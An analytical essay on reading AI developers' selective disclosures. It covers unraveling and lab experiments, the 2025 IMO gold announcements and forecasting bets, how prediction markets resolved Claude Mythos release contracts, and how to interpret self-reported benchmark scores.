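How far the second figure moves depends on what share of companies at level 5 would hide the result. If half would, silence leaves the chance of level 5 at 20%, but if only a tenth would, the chance drops to 9%. Outsiders can't count hidden results, so they have to guess this share from what they know of the company's motives. The guess matters a great deal for questions about the dangerous capabilities that governments care about most, but little for questions with a moderate threshold, such as a pass on a professional exam.

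A company may stay silent even if it is not sure that publicity would hurt it. *Silence is safest* (Bond and Zeng, 2022) models a risk-averse firm that does not know what its audience wants. Investors, for example, may welcome news that alarms a regulator. Publishing an extreme result, high or low, is risky because it would please one audience and upset the other, while a middling result gets a similar reception from both. Firms therefore publish middling results and withhold extreme ones. Audiences who understand this respond to silence with an average of their responses to the two extremes, which makes silence safer than publishing an extreme result. *Voluntary disclosure of verifiable information with general preferences and information endowment uncertainty* (Hummel, Morgan and Stocken, 2024) finds the same pattern under a different condition, when the sender's preferences depend less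 on the facts than the receiver's do.

There is some evidence of this pattern outside AI. *Silence is Safest*, Bond and Zeng's summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, cites a finding that top business schools are the least likely to disclose their rankings and mid-ranked schools the most likely. Similarly, the highest-rated restaurants do not display their hygiene ratings, while those rated somewhat lower do. However, a famous school may keep quiet because everyone already knows it is good, an explanation that would not fit an AI company with a secret model.

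### What people infer in the laboratory

Unraveling requires receivers to think through several steps about what a silent sender must be hiding. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested whether people do this in a simple sender-receiver game. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. They withheld more when they expected receivers to be more trusting, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback.

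In *Spin Doctors*, Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann (2021) ran a version of this game that added vague messages. They assigned 158 people in Munich to be senders or receivers for 15 rounds. In each round, the sender saw a number from 0 to 5, each equally likely, and the receiver had to guess it. They rewarded senders for high guesses and receivers for accurate ones. In one treatment, with 78 people, the sender could disclose the exact number or nothing. In the other, with 80, the sender could also send any range that contained the number, such as "2 to 5". Senders could not send false messages.

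When senders could send only exact messages, they almost never disclosed a 0 or a 1, but they disclosed a 2 about 40% of the time and higher numbers more than 80% of the time. When the sender was silent, the true number averaged about 1.25, and receivers guessed about 1.65. The gap is modest but agrees with the finding by Jin and colleagues.

When senders could report ranges, they used them to make their numbers look higher. The most common message from a sender with a 3 was "3 to 5", and from a sender with a 4 it was "4 to 5". A fully strategic receiver should guess the bottom of such a range, because a sender with a higher number would have started the range higher, while a naive receiver would guess the midpoint. Guesses clustered at these two points. Averaged over silence and vague messages, receivers guessed a quarter of the way up the range, while the true number was only 13% of the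 way up.

Deversi and colleagues classed 57% of receivers as sophisticated, meaning that they chose the midpoint in fewer than 15% of the rounds where the sender had not disclosed the exact number. Receivers also learned over the rounds. In the treatment with ranges, their average guess fell from 32% of the way up in the first five rounds to 19% in the last five, which was still too high.

The evidence is mixed on whether requiring senders to be exact would leave receivers better informed. The exact-or-nothing rule reduced disclosure from 75% of rounds to 51.5%, and it reduced the average error by only 0.06 on the six-point scale, which could easily be due to chance. Among naive receivers the reduction was 0.25, which is statistically significant. The overall effect was also significant in the 70% of rounds where senders followed the theory, but the researchers chose that restriction after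 seeing the data.

Deversi and colleagues cite three other experiments, from 1989 to 2003, that found complete unraveling after enough repetition in markets where several receivers bid against one another. They also cite a 2019 experiment by Jin and colleagues in which senders had to disclose their number but could present it as a long sum. Senders with low numbers made the sums complicated, and some receivers overrated their own ability to add them up. A technical report might similarly obscure a weak result by scattering it across several tables.

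In *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* (2025), Farina and Leccese report an experiment that varies whether the sender's information has one attribute or two. Their motivating example is a firm that sells in Boston and New York but gives investors figures only for New York. Senders disclosed more unfavourable information with two attributes than with one, possibly because a missing figure is easier to notice next to a published one. If so, readers may find it easier to be sceptical of a company that publishes a mathematics score but no coding score than of one that publishes neither.

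These experiments isolate a mistake in reasoning well, but they cannot show how often people make that mistake when judging AI companies. The participants are typically students, and in Munich they earned about €15 on average for 45 minutes. Professional forecasters may be more careful, and a company's communications staff are more practised than a student sender. Receivers in Munich also learned the true number after each round, whereas a forecaster may wait years to learn what a company was hiding, or never find out.

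The biggest difference is that every receiver in Munich knew that the sender had a number, wanted a high guess and could not lie. The task is harder without a known motive. Deversi and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment by Hagenbach and Perez-Richet in which receivers did worse when senders' incentives ran in a circle, so that no single sceptical reading worked for every message. An AI company that wants to impress customers and reassure regulators may put its readers in a comparable position. AI companies can also make claims that outsiders cannot verify, and none of the results above apply if those claims are false.

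### Reading "more than 80%"

Suppose a company announces that its new model scores "more than 80%" on a benchmark. In a similar example from Milgrom, a salesman says that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard, and the buyer might infer that it does not exceed the standard by much. By the same reasoning, a strategic reader concludes that the model's score is just above 80%, because a company with 88% would have said so. A naive reader who considers every score from 80% to 100% equally likely guesses 90%. If the figures from Munich carried over directly, the average reader would guess 85% and the true score would average about 83%.

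The strategic reading is better when the company is plainly advertising, knows the exact score and could have printed it. Even then, writers like round numbers. If a company would say "more than 90%" for any score above 90% and "more than 80%" for any score from 80% to 90%, the best guess for a score reported as "more than 80%" is about 85%.

In several situations neither reading is safe:

- The company wants to understate the result. A model that scores 95% on a test of hacking skill also scores more than 80%, and a cautious company may prefer the weaker statement.
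- The score varies. If repeated runs gave anything from 81% to 89%, "more than 80%" is an honest summary. Deversi and colleagues acknowledge that vagueness can serve to convey uncertainty, and that forcing a single figure would then make readers overconfident.
- The number comes from elsewhere. If a safety policy or a customer's contract sets a threshold of 80%, the company may be reporting only that the model crossed it.
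- The test conditions differ. The company may have let the model try each problem many times and counted the best attempt. Under the conditions that a forecasting question specifies, the score could be below 80%.

Whether this matters depends on the question's threshold. If the criteria require at least 80% and allow the company's test conditions, the announcement is enough to resolve the question. If they require at least 85%, the strategic reader expects a no, while the naive reader gives a 75% chance of yes. At a threshold of 95%, the forecast can depend mostly on the chance that the company deliberately understated its score, even if that chance is small. If the true score is above 95% for one such announcement in ten, a reader who always assumes the lower bound will assign zero probability to something that happens 10% of the time.

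### The case for and against adverse inference

Drawing an adverse inference means reading a missing detail against the party that could have supplied it. The main argument for doing so is that this party could easily have settled the matter and chose not to. In the unraveling model, the inference is correct and also makes companies publish. In laboratory experiments, people tend to be too trusting, so a rule that pushes them towards scepticism should improve their guesses on average.

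The argument is strongest when the company has already said something favourable. If it announces a high score but leaves out the number of attempts, it almost certainly knows that number, clearly wants to impress, and could easily have included it. Complete silence is harder to interpret. Deversi and colleagues make the related point that regulators may find it very hard to tell whether a silent firm is hiding something or has no information, but can easily recognise a vague statement.

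One objection to adverse inference is that a company may have a legitimate reason to leave a detail out, or may not know that anyone is waiting for it. The engineer who writes a launch post has probably never read the forecasting question that depends on it, so an omission that looks suspicious to a forecaster may be an accident.

The incentive argument is also weaker in forecasting than in commerce. A customer who assumes the worst can refuse to buy, which costs the company money. If a resolver assumes the worst and resolves the question as no, the forecasters who said yes lose points or money, but the company usually loses nothing, so it has little reason to publish more next time.

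Resolvers can justify adverse inference mainly when the resolution criteria include it from the start, since forecasters can then allow for it. Someone who wants to know what the model can do has to consider what the company would have gained by reporting each missing result. If a company launches a coding product without reporting a score on the benchmark that all its competitors report, the score is probably poor. But if it says nothing about whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, the result could be reassuring or alarming, or there may be no result.

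## The 2025 AI Olympiad gold and the Mythos release under different rules

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an unreleased model had reached the gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the best-known mathematics contest for school students. Forecasters had been betting on such a result since 2021, under rules that differed on who had to confirm it and whether the model had to be publicly available, so the two announcements justified a yes on some questions but not others. A year later, two exchanges gave traders opposite answers about the release of an Anthropic model called Mythos.

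### What the two companies announced

IMO contestants get six problems, three on each of two days, with four and a half hours a day. Each problem is worth seven points. Gold in 2025 required 35 of 42 points, the score for five complete solutions.

OpenAI announced its result first, on Saturday, July 19. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reprints the statement by Alexander Wei of OpenAI. An experimental language model worked from the official problem statements, under the students' time limits and without tools or internet access. It solved the first five problems and offered no solution to the sixth. Three former IMO medalists chosen by OpenAI graded each proof independently, then agreed unanimously on the final scores. The company published the proofs but said it would not release a model this good at mathematics for several months.

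On Monday, Luong and Lockhart (2025) reported in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that Google's model had solved the same five problems within the time limit. IMO coordinators, who mark the students' work, graded its proofs by the same criteria, and the IMO's president confirmed the score of 35 points. This made Google's grading more independent than OpenAI's.

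However, Luong and Lockhart also state that the IMO's review covered only the submitted answers, not the system or the process behind them. A coordinator can tell that a proof is correct, but not how long the model took, how many attempts the company made or whether a person helped. For those details, both results depend on the developer's word. These details matter because a year earlier Google's systems had needed experts to translate the problems and two to three days of computation to score 28.

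The IMO had no settled procedure for AI entries that wrote their proofs in ordinary language. Myers and Buzzard (2025) discussed this in late June on a forum for users of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Myers pointed out that the IMO does not publish its marking schemes, so developers who wanted a comparable score should already have asked the organisers for coordinators to mark their entries. Noam Brown of OpenAI later said the IMO had invited the company to a contest in Lean, which it declined, but had never offered it one in ordinary language. Someone involved in the official assessment thought OpenAI could have joined if it had asked.

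The mathematician Terence Tao explained why missing rules matter with the example of a six-student Olympiad team. The team leader might give the students days instead of hours, rewrite the questions, let them work together or submit only the best of their solutions. Students who might miss a bronze medal under normal conditions could then reliably win gold. If none of this works, the leader can withdraw the team with no record that it took part. Tao declined to comment on any self-reported result whose method had not been disclosed in advance.

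*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* accepts these objections but replies that almost all high-school students would score zero even with most of those advantages. This is a fair reason to call the result impressive, but it doesn't help a resolver whose question specifies a time limit and a single entry. Tao's last case, the silent withdrawal, also limits what anyone can infer about other developers, because a company that failed in July 2025 had no reason to mention it.

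### The bet and the open-source condition

The best-known forecasts of this event came from Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers who disagreed about how AI progress would unfold. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* reproduces their exchange. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before one of the contests up to 2025 could win gold in it, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%.

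They did not bet money, but a logarithmic score can measure how much credit each stood to gain. If we take Yudkowsky's forecast as exactly 16%, a yes favours him by log₂(0.16/0.08), or one bit, while a no favours Christiano by log₂(0.92/0.84), or only 0.13 bits. Wrongly recording a no would therefore have denied Yudkowsky much more credit than it gave Christiano.

Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano both started from the IMO Grand Challenge, which called for an AI that wins gold and required developers to open-source it before the first day of the contest. Yudkowsky called this requirement a "foolish little real-world obstacle" that could stop people from judging a claim true even if the technical capability existed, so he restated his forecast to be about the capability itself. His concern proved largely right in July 2025, when both winning models were closed and could not have met the requirement.

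Requiring the code to be public before the contest lets outsiders run the system themselves. In the comments on another Manifold market, *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, a trader worried that a company could try many versions of a system, or adjust it after seeing the problems, and outsiders would "just be taking the AI developer's word for it". The market's author replied that he knew of no verification requirement that would stop such cheating and still let him count an announcement like Google's from 2024, if that system had kept to the time limit.

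An open-source condition thus reduces the risk of a false yes but raises the risk of a false no. In 2025 a false no was the much more likely error, because the companies with the strongest systems did not publish them. Christiano tried to avoid both errors with a more detailed rule.

### Christiano's rules for the bet

Before the 2025 contest, Christiano wrote that he would decide whether to concede by looking for a credible public announcement that an AI built before July 15, 2025 had answered enough of that year's problems fully correctly to win gold. The bet was therefore about what an AI could do, with a public report as the evidence. The announcement could come after July 15, and the public did not need access to the AI.

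**Grading.** Christiano expected any company entering the contest to grade its own proofs, and he would accept its conclusion if it looked defensible to him. He would give no partial credit, but he did not want to argue over whether a proof deserved six points or seven. If there was serious doubt about the grade and no defensible claim to gold, he would resolve to his own probability that the proofs would have earned full marks. To estimate that, he would imagine a capable team leader arguing the AI's case to the jury. If a proof was so unlike anything a student could write that he could not guess the jury's reaction, he would lean towards no.

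A fractional resolution of this kind is fairer than a forced yes or no when the evidence is balanced. But it requires forecasters to predict one man's opinion, and he had a stake in the answer. The clause was not needed in the end because official graders had approved Google's five proofs, so the bet did not depend on whether OpenAI's three medalists had graded strictly enough.

**Running time.** The system had four and a half hours for each day's problems, but some companies might report a time only for the problems they solved. Suppose an AI solves problem 4 almost instantly and one of the two remaining problems that day, and the company reports nothing about the other. Christiano would assume that the AI divided its time equally between those two, spending 2.25 hours on each. The solution would therefore count if its reported time was two hours, but not if it was three.

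If the company gave no running time, Christiano would first ask for it. If he got no answer and the design seemed to benefit from very large amounts of computation, he would assume that the system had exceeded the limit and that the company had left out the details for that reason. This is an adverse inference, but he would draw it only after giving the company a chance to reply, and only with a separate reason to suspect a long run. He thought this clause might matter, but doubted that several of the others would. Both companies then stated that they had kept to the time limit, so he never had to use it.

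**Repeated attempts.** An AI counted as built before the contest only if, by then, its software was written, its computers existed, and someone had chosen the settings for the attempt. A company was not allowed to define a hundred systems, or make a hundred full attempts, and report only the one that won. A system with a 5% chance of gold on each independent attempt would have a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of winning at least once in a hundred attempts. A company could still divide its computing power among many approaches within the time limit, as long as an automated rule chose the final answer. A hundred separate companies could also make one attempt each.

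**Changes after the contest.** Christiano accepted that outsiders might not know whether a company had adjusted its system after seeing the problems. He would give the company the benefit of the doubt if the attempt took place less than a week after the contest and nothing clearly suggested an adjustment. He would be more suspicious of a later attempt, because a company whose system was ready beforehand has no obvious reason to wait. Both companies announced their results by July 21, one day after the scheduled end of the IMO, so both qualified for the benefit of the doubt.

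Christiano thus held the missing information about the time limit against the company, but gave it the benefit of the doubt on whether anyone had changed a setting. This is reasonable, because a company that kept to the time limit can easily say so, but it can hardly prove that nobody changed a setting. Still, a team could adjust a system within hours of seeing the problems, and neither the IMO's graders nor Christiano could have detected it.

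The deadline remained somewhat ambiguous. Yudkowsky had spoken of a capability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano meant an AI built before that summer's contest. Christiano said he would have given about 10% instead of 8% if developers could attempt the 2025 problems until December. Manifold's market would resolve to yes if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded, which avoided a choice between the two versions. One trader feared that a bettor would make an ambiguous statement, claiming to have been right in spirit but admitting to having lost by the letter of the bet. The July results satisfied both versions. Christiano confirmed the outcome, and the market resolved to yes.

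The price was above 80% earlier that year but had fallen to 45% shortly before the contest. It jumped to 93% after OpenAI's announcement. Most traders evidently expected the bettors to accept a developer's report about a model that nobody else could use.

### The same result under other rules

The opening question in Polymarket's contract was whether any AI would get an IMO gold medal by December 31, 2025. But its listed sources were the IMO Grand Challenge and the Artificial Intelligence Math Olympiad (AIMO) prize, and the contract could resolve to yes only if one of them showed that an AI had won the challenge or prize. Trading totaled about $1 million. In the last recorded trades, months after the IMO's president had confirmed Google's score, yes shares cost 0.1 cents.

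Kalshi's market *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* relied on nearly the same authorities: the Grand Challenge committee and XTX Markets, the trading firm that funds the AIMO prize. In spring 2025 a yes contract there cost 30 cents, while the Manifold market that accepted reports in reliable publications stood at 69%. Different traders and stakes may explain part of the gap, but anyone who expected a closed model to win the first gold had good reason to pay less on Kalshi.

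Metaculus had two narrower questions. *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) covers only open-source systems, so the July results could not resolve it. *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* also excludes the two models as they stood in July, because they were not available to the public.

A third group of questions had rules meant to keep the contest's answers from reaching the model. Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) required credible evidence that people outside the developer had run the system and produced the solutions. Access for a few outside safety testers was enough, but purely internal tools such as Google's AlphaProof did not count. Manifold's *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal* also accepted a model that its developer had only described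 in detail in a paper.

| Question | What a yes required | Outcome or last recorded forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold, the bet | Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledges that an AI succeeded | Yes, with Christiano confirming |
| Manifold, publicly accessible | Outsiders can run a model available before the contest and get gold-level solutions | No, on July 29, 2025 |
| Manifold, published before the contest | A public model, or one described in detail in a paper, reaches gold | 6% in August 2025 |
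| Polymarket | The Grand Challenge or AIMO shows that an AI has won | Yes at 0.1 cents near the end |
| Kalshi | An AI wins gold before 2026, verified by the Grand Challenge committee and XTX Markets | Yes at 30 cents in spring 2025 |
| Metaculus, open-source | An open-source AI wins gold | Open in autumn 2025, estimate August 15, 2026 |
| Metaculus, public model | A publicly available language model achieves gold | Median of November 21, 2025, in early 2025 |

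Only the first two rows contain a final verdict on the July results. Polymarket's price of a tenth of a cent for a yes is nearly a final verdict of no, because hardly anyone would sell at that price if they saw a realistic chance of the contract paying a dollar. Kalshi's price dates from before the contest, so it doesn't show how the exchange settled the contract.

The yes on the bet follows from Christiano's text and serves the bet's purpose, which was to find out whether AI had reached this level. A no on Polymarket also follows from the contract's text, since neither company had won the challenge or the prize, but it defeats the purpose that most readers would infer from the first sentence. Someone who looked up the market in December 2025 to learn whether AI could win IMO gold would have got the wrong answer. The choice of sources caused this problem, because an organization that awards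 a prize under its own entry conditions reports on that prize and has no duty to announce that somebody else's system did the same thing. The Metaculus questions avoid this problem because their titles include the restriction.

The "no" resolution on public accessibility is harder to judge. The market's creator relied on MathArena, a project that had tested public models on the 2025 problems and found none close to gold. A trader objected that researchers had just obtained solutions to five problems from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model available before the contest. The researchers described their prompts as very general. The creator replied that the researchers had given the model hints and sampled it repeatedly. The creator added that people who know the solutions can nudge a model towards them, in the extreme case by pasting a solution into the prompt.

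Read literally, the rule might have allowed a yes, since it asked only for credible evidence that outsiders had produced the solutions. The creator's decision fits his stated aim of limiting what the model could learn about the contest. He also said that if somebody found a prompting method that won gold on the 2025 problems, and the same method with the same models then reached gold or close to it in 2026, he would pay yes bettors twice what they would have won. This is a good test of his judgement because nobody could have fitted the method to problems that did not yet exist.

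The bet correctly resolved yes, but the result revealed less about AI than headlines suggested. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything they had managed. A gold medal on a different set of problems could therefore have meant something else. Christiano had separately forecast a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, which in 2025 was the sixth. Neither company's model solved it.

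### Mythos and the meaning of "release"

The markets on Claude Mythos concerned what its developer might do with an existing model, whereas the IMO questions all concerned something an AI had done. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, reports that a data leak revealed the model in March 2026. Anthropic announced it in April and called it a "step change" in capabilities. The company thought it too dangerous for general release because of its skill at finding security weaknesses, so it gave access to selected partners through Project Glasswing, a programme meant to help them strengthen their defences first.

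Polymarket's *Claude Mythos released by…?* depended on when the general public would get the model. An open beta or open waiting list would count, but a closed beta or other private access would not, so the partners' access in April could not resolve the market to yes. Orrery's *Will a Claude Mythos model be released by June 15, 2026?* (2026) recorded a price of 11 cents on May 30.

That 11% price was traders' estimate of the chance that Anthropic would open the model to everyone within 16 days, not the chance that it had such a model. The company had already announced the model, and partners were using it. Anthropic had said that wider access would depend on better safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Progress on safeguards, commercial plans and the view of the US government could all move the price without any change in what the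 model could do.

On June 9 Anthropic launched two products built on the same underlying model. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, which passes certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and copying models to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to vetted users. The public could therefore use the underlying model, but not under the Mythos name.

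Polymarket's contracts resolved to yes. Orrery's *Will a Claude Mythos model be released by June 9, 2026?* (2026) recorded the contract text for the June 9 deadline. By June 13, that text accepted any model that Anthropic officially describes as "Mythos-class", which clearly included Fable 5. The text recorded in May was narrower and required either the name "Claude Mythos" or confirmation, from Anthropic or credible reporting, that the product was the leaked model.

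Under the May wording, whether Fable 5 counted would have been disputable. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) described it as a version of Mythos, which supports a yes. But Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shared a model that was newer than the one in the leak. A trader who in May bought no on the June 15 deadline, expecting the name to matter, then saw yes go to 100%. The broader wording gave a more sensible answer, but traders had been pricing a different rule two weeks earlier.

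Kalshi's contracts resolved the other way. Solflare's *When will Anthropic release Mythos?* reproduces the rule, which required Anthropic to release "a model called Mythos" to the public, outside a closed beta, but allowed access to require an expensive subscription. The page also names OpenAI as the source that verifies the outcome, presumably by mistake, since OpenAI has no special knowledge of a rival's product launches.

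Before the launch, traders put the chance of a qualifying release by the end of the year at 90%. Octagon AI's *Anthropic Mythos release date prediction market odds* (2026) reports that after traders read the terms of access, the August 1 contract fell 82 percentage points to 7%, and the contracts for all eight deadlines fell at least 60 points. The public first got a model of this class that same day, but someone who followed only the chart might have thought that Anthropic had suffered a serious setback.

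Hari (2026) reports in *Anthropic Mythos Release Date Odds* that the deadlines of June 15, July 1, August 1 and September 1 all resolved no. On September 1 Anthropic repeated the arrangement, releasing Fable 5.1 to the public and Mythos 5.1 to vetted organisations. A second Kalshi market, which counted models branded either "Mythos" or "Fable", resolved yes that afternoon. The market that required the name "Mythos" stayed open. Anthropic could have made it resolve yes by selling a Mythos-branded subscription, even without improving the model.

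Kalshi's no and Polymarket's yes are both correct under the wording of their contracts. Polymarket's answer is more useful to someone who wants to know when the public could first use a model of this class. Kalshi's might interest someone who wanted to know when the less restricted product would become public, but it depended on the product's name, which is an unreliable guide to how restricted the product is. If Anthropic had called the restricted public version "Mythos Lite", Kalshi's contract would probably have resolved yes even with the same safeguards.

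The public release settled some questions about capability, because customers could now test Anthropic's claims about coding and other office work. The company said that at least 95% of sessions ran entirely on Fable 5. But the claims that had made Mythos controversial were about hacking, and the public could check those little better than in April. Axios reports that in Anthropic's testing, Mythos needed 31 minutes to write a working attack on an already disclosed flaw in Windows. Ordinary customers could not check this with Fable 5, because such requests went to Opus 4.8.

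Access can also end without any loss of capability. On June 12 Anthropic suspended both models under an export-control directive from the US government, and Fable 5 returned to the public on July 1. In the meantime, Polymarket ran a contract, *Will Claude Mythos 5 be restored for US customers by June 30* (2026), on whether at least one American partner or client would regain access, so private access was enough this time. The contract's introduction described the model as "released" to approved partners in April, although the earlier contracts did not count that event as a release.

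## Questions about benchmark scores that developers report themselves

Question writers often avoid disputed words such as "release" by asking for a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method. But for the strongest models, the developer often runs the test and chooses the model version and settings.

### The 2025 AI Digest survey

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast AI progress through December 2025. Epoch AI analysed the 421 responses. Nearly three quarters of respondents said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Some questions covered revenue, public opinion and OpenAI's own risk ratings, and five asked for the best score on a benchmark linked to AI research.

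| Benchmark | Tasks | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Real software problems in Python | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Tasks from professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a desktop computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
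| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics with checkable answers | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

On RE-Bench, the starting code scores 0 and a solution by human experts scores 1, so a model that beats the experts' solution scores above 1. The other figures are percentages of tasks solved.

While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, an unreleased model, and claimed that it scored about 72% on SWE-bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who finished third, had registered her forecasts on December 13, about a week too early to use these figures. According to Eli Lifland's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, two thirds of the ranked respondents answered after the announcement. Before the announcement, the median FrontierMath forecast was about 30% below the eventual result. Afterwards, it was about 10% above. OpenAI's claim therefore raised the forecasts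 substantially and made them more accurate.

### How far expected secrecy explains the Cybench miss

The largest error was on Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Epoch AI read the explanations that a few dozen respondents gave for their forecasts and suggests two causes. Some respondents called the benchmark hard without extrapolating from earlier scores. Many also thought that developers would prefer not to report a high score, because it would suggest that the model is good at cyberattacks and bring scrutiny.

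A respondent who expects secrecy should forecast a lower published score than the one she thinks models will reach. Suppose that her beliefs about the best score any model will reach follow a bell curve centred on 70%, with an 80% chance that it falls between 51% and 89%. Suppose she also sees a 30% chance that developers publish nothing above the old record. Her median for the published score is then the value x for which

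0.30 + 0.70 × (chance that the best score is below x) = 0.50

The chance in brackets must be 29%, so x is about 62%. In this invented case, eight of the 20 missing points come from expecting secrecy, and the other 12 come from underestimating the technology.

The survey did not ask for the two beliefs separately, so nobody can calculate the real split. The OSWorld result suggests that secrecy was not the main cause. Developers had no comparable reason to hide that a model can duplicate presentation slides, yet the median OSWorld forecast was also too low, by almost 13 points. Some respondents gave ranges they were 80% sure of. On Cybench, 70% of these ranges contained the final score, so most of these respondents had considered such a score possible.

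The expectation of secrecy was also wrong in this case. Anthropic itself published the winning score, which Claude Opus 4.5 achieved. Even if it hadn't, outsiders could have run Cybench's public tasks on the model once it was on sale. A developer can't easily hide a model's score on a public test unless the model is kept internal.

Even this result was slightly incomplete. Cotra notes that Anthropic ran only 39 of the 40 tasks and that the model solved 32 of them, or 82%. The missing task hardly matters, because the full score would have been either 80% or 82.5%.

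### Why the best reported score is a lower bound

Suppose five models exist and would score 70%, 74%, 78%, 83% and 90% on a test. If only the first three scores are public, the best reported score is 78% and the best existing score is 90%. Publishing another score can raise the best reported score but cannot lower it. As long as the published scores are accurate, the best reported score is therefore a lower bound on the best existing score.

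A reported score of 82% is enough to show that some model can reach 80%. If the highest reported score is 75%, there may still be a model that can reach 80%, but it may be secret or nobody may have tested it.

The RE-Bench question, for example, resolved at 1.13, the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.2 could plausibly have scored higher if someone had evaluated them. The median forecast of 1.1 was therefore very close to the reported score but may have underestimated what AI could do.

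The RE-Bench figure has a second gap, because the evaluation of Gemini covered only five of the seven tasks. A score on part of a test can be higher than the full score, since the missing tasks may be harder. If Gemini had made no progress on the other two, its average over all seven would have been 5 × 1.13 / 7, or 0.81. Epoch AI lists a theoretical maximum for each task. If the missing tasks were the two with the highest maximums, and Gemini had reached both, the average would have been 1.53. These extremes are unlikely, but the range between them is much wider than the 0.03 difference between the forecast and the resolution.

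OSWorld's resolution changed from 66.3% to 72.6% after Epoch AI published its analysis, which doubled the median forecast's error from 6.3 points to 12.6. Epoch AI doesn't give a reason for the change, but when a resolver overlooks a report and finds it later, any correction will be upwards. The benchmark also changed after people made their forecasts in December 2024. A major update in July 2025 altered most of its tasks, and about a tenth of them rely on live data from the web.

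Chance can also push a reported score above a model's real ability. If a model would solve 82% of similar tasks in the long run, its score on 39 tasks has a standard error of about six points, so scores of 76% and 88% would both be unremarkable. When a resolver takes the highest of many such scores, luck has probably raised it somewhat. This matters little when the highest score is far above a question's threshold, but a score just over the threshold is weak evidence that the model's real ability is that high.

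### Two scores for o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024, OpenAI claimed that o3 could solve over 25% of FrontierMath. Epoch AI, which created the benchmark, tested the o3 model released in April 2025 and found that it solved about 10% (Jackson, 2025, *OpenAI Model Wins Gold at International Mathematical Olympiad*). Epoch AI's highest score for o3 has since risen to 18.7%.

Jackson treats the gap as a mark against OpenAI's reputation. That would be fair if both organisations had measured the same thing, but two scores for the same model name on the same benchmark can differ for several reasons:

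- Model version: a developer may announce one version and release another. In OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), the two main results for o3 came from different versions, the later of which had newer training data.
- Compute: a model can spend more computation on each problem or make more attempts. OpenAI found that its earlier model o1 did better at competition mathematics when it used more computation to answer.
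- Problem set: the owner of a benchmark may correct, add or remove problems. Epoch AI added a fourth and harder tier to FrontierMath in the summer of 2025.
- Scaffold: this is the software around the model, which may give it tools or select among its answers. On the contest site CodeForces, a version of o1 called o1-ioi had a rating of 1807. Its rating rose to 2092 when a simple filter rejected programs that failed the public tests, and to 2214 with OpenAI's full selection method.

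A difference in model version is an obvious possible explanation, because OpenAI made its claim about four months before the release. But Epoch AI's own two figures for o3 are almost nine points apart, so differences in testing can also account for much of such a gap without any dishonesty. OpenAI's figure may have been accurate for the system it tested, but it was a poor guide to what customers would get, and readers in December 2024 had no way to know how far off it would be.

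A question on whether any model would reach 20% by mid-2025 would have resolved yes based on OpenAI's report and no based on Epoch AI's measurement. The AI Digest survey used a starting figure of about 24% from OpenAI and a resolution of 40.7% from Epoch AI. Scores rose in 2025 by about 17 points if measured from OpenAI's figure, or by 22 if measured from Epoch AI's best score for o3.

Such a dispute can no longer arise over FrontierMath. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 98% on the benchmark's hardest tier in *GPT-6 Astra*, its launch page for the model of that name. A gap of 15 points could decide a question when the best models scored between 10% and 25%, but two accurate scores near 100% cannot differ by that much.

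### The informatics Olympiad question

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is the programming counterpart of the mathematics contest. Contestants have ten hours over two days to solve six problems. They can submit up to 50 programs for each problem and get limited feedback on each attempt. Metaculus' *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad* (2022) resolved to February 3, 2025. The forecasters' median date was November 28, 2025, and they had put a 25% chance on a date before March 1.

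No AI won a medal at a contest that February. OpenAI's paper on competitive programming, which came out that month, almost certainly settled the question. Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on the IOI* took its resolution from Metaculus. A month after the paper appeared, a Manifold trader linked to it as evidence of the gold and remarked that nobody there seemed to have noticed, which suggests that traders can miss even a public report that affects their bets.

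OpenAI had entered the 2024 contest live with o1-ioi, which scored 213 points and ranked around the middle of the field. Some months later it gave the same six problems to an early version of o3. The model generated 1,024 programs for each problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation to generate. These scored 395.64 out of 600, above the gold threshold of about 360.

OpenAI described o3 in the paper as "soon-to-be-released", and outsiders could not run the version it had tested. The question therefore resolved based on OpenAI's own account of how an internal model did on a past contest.

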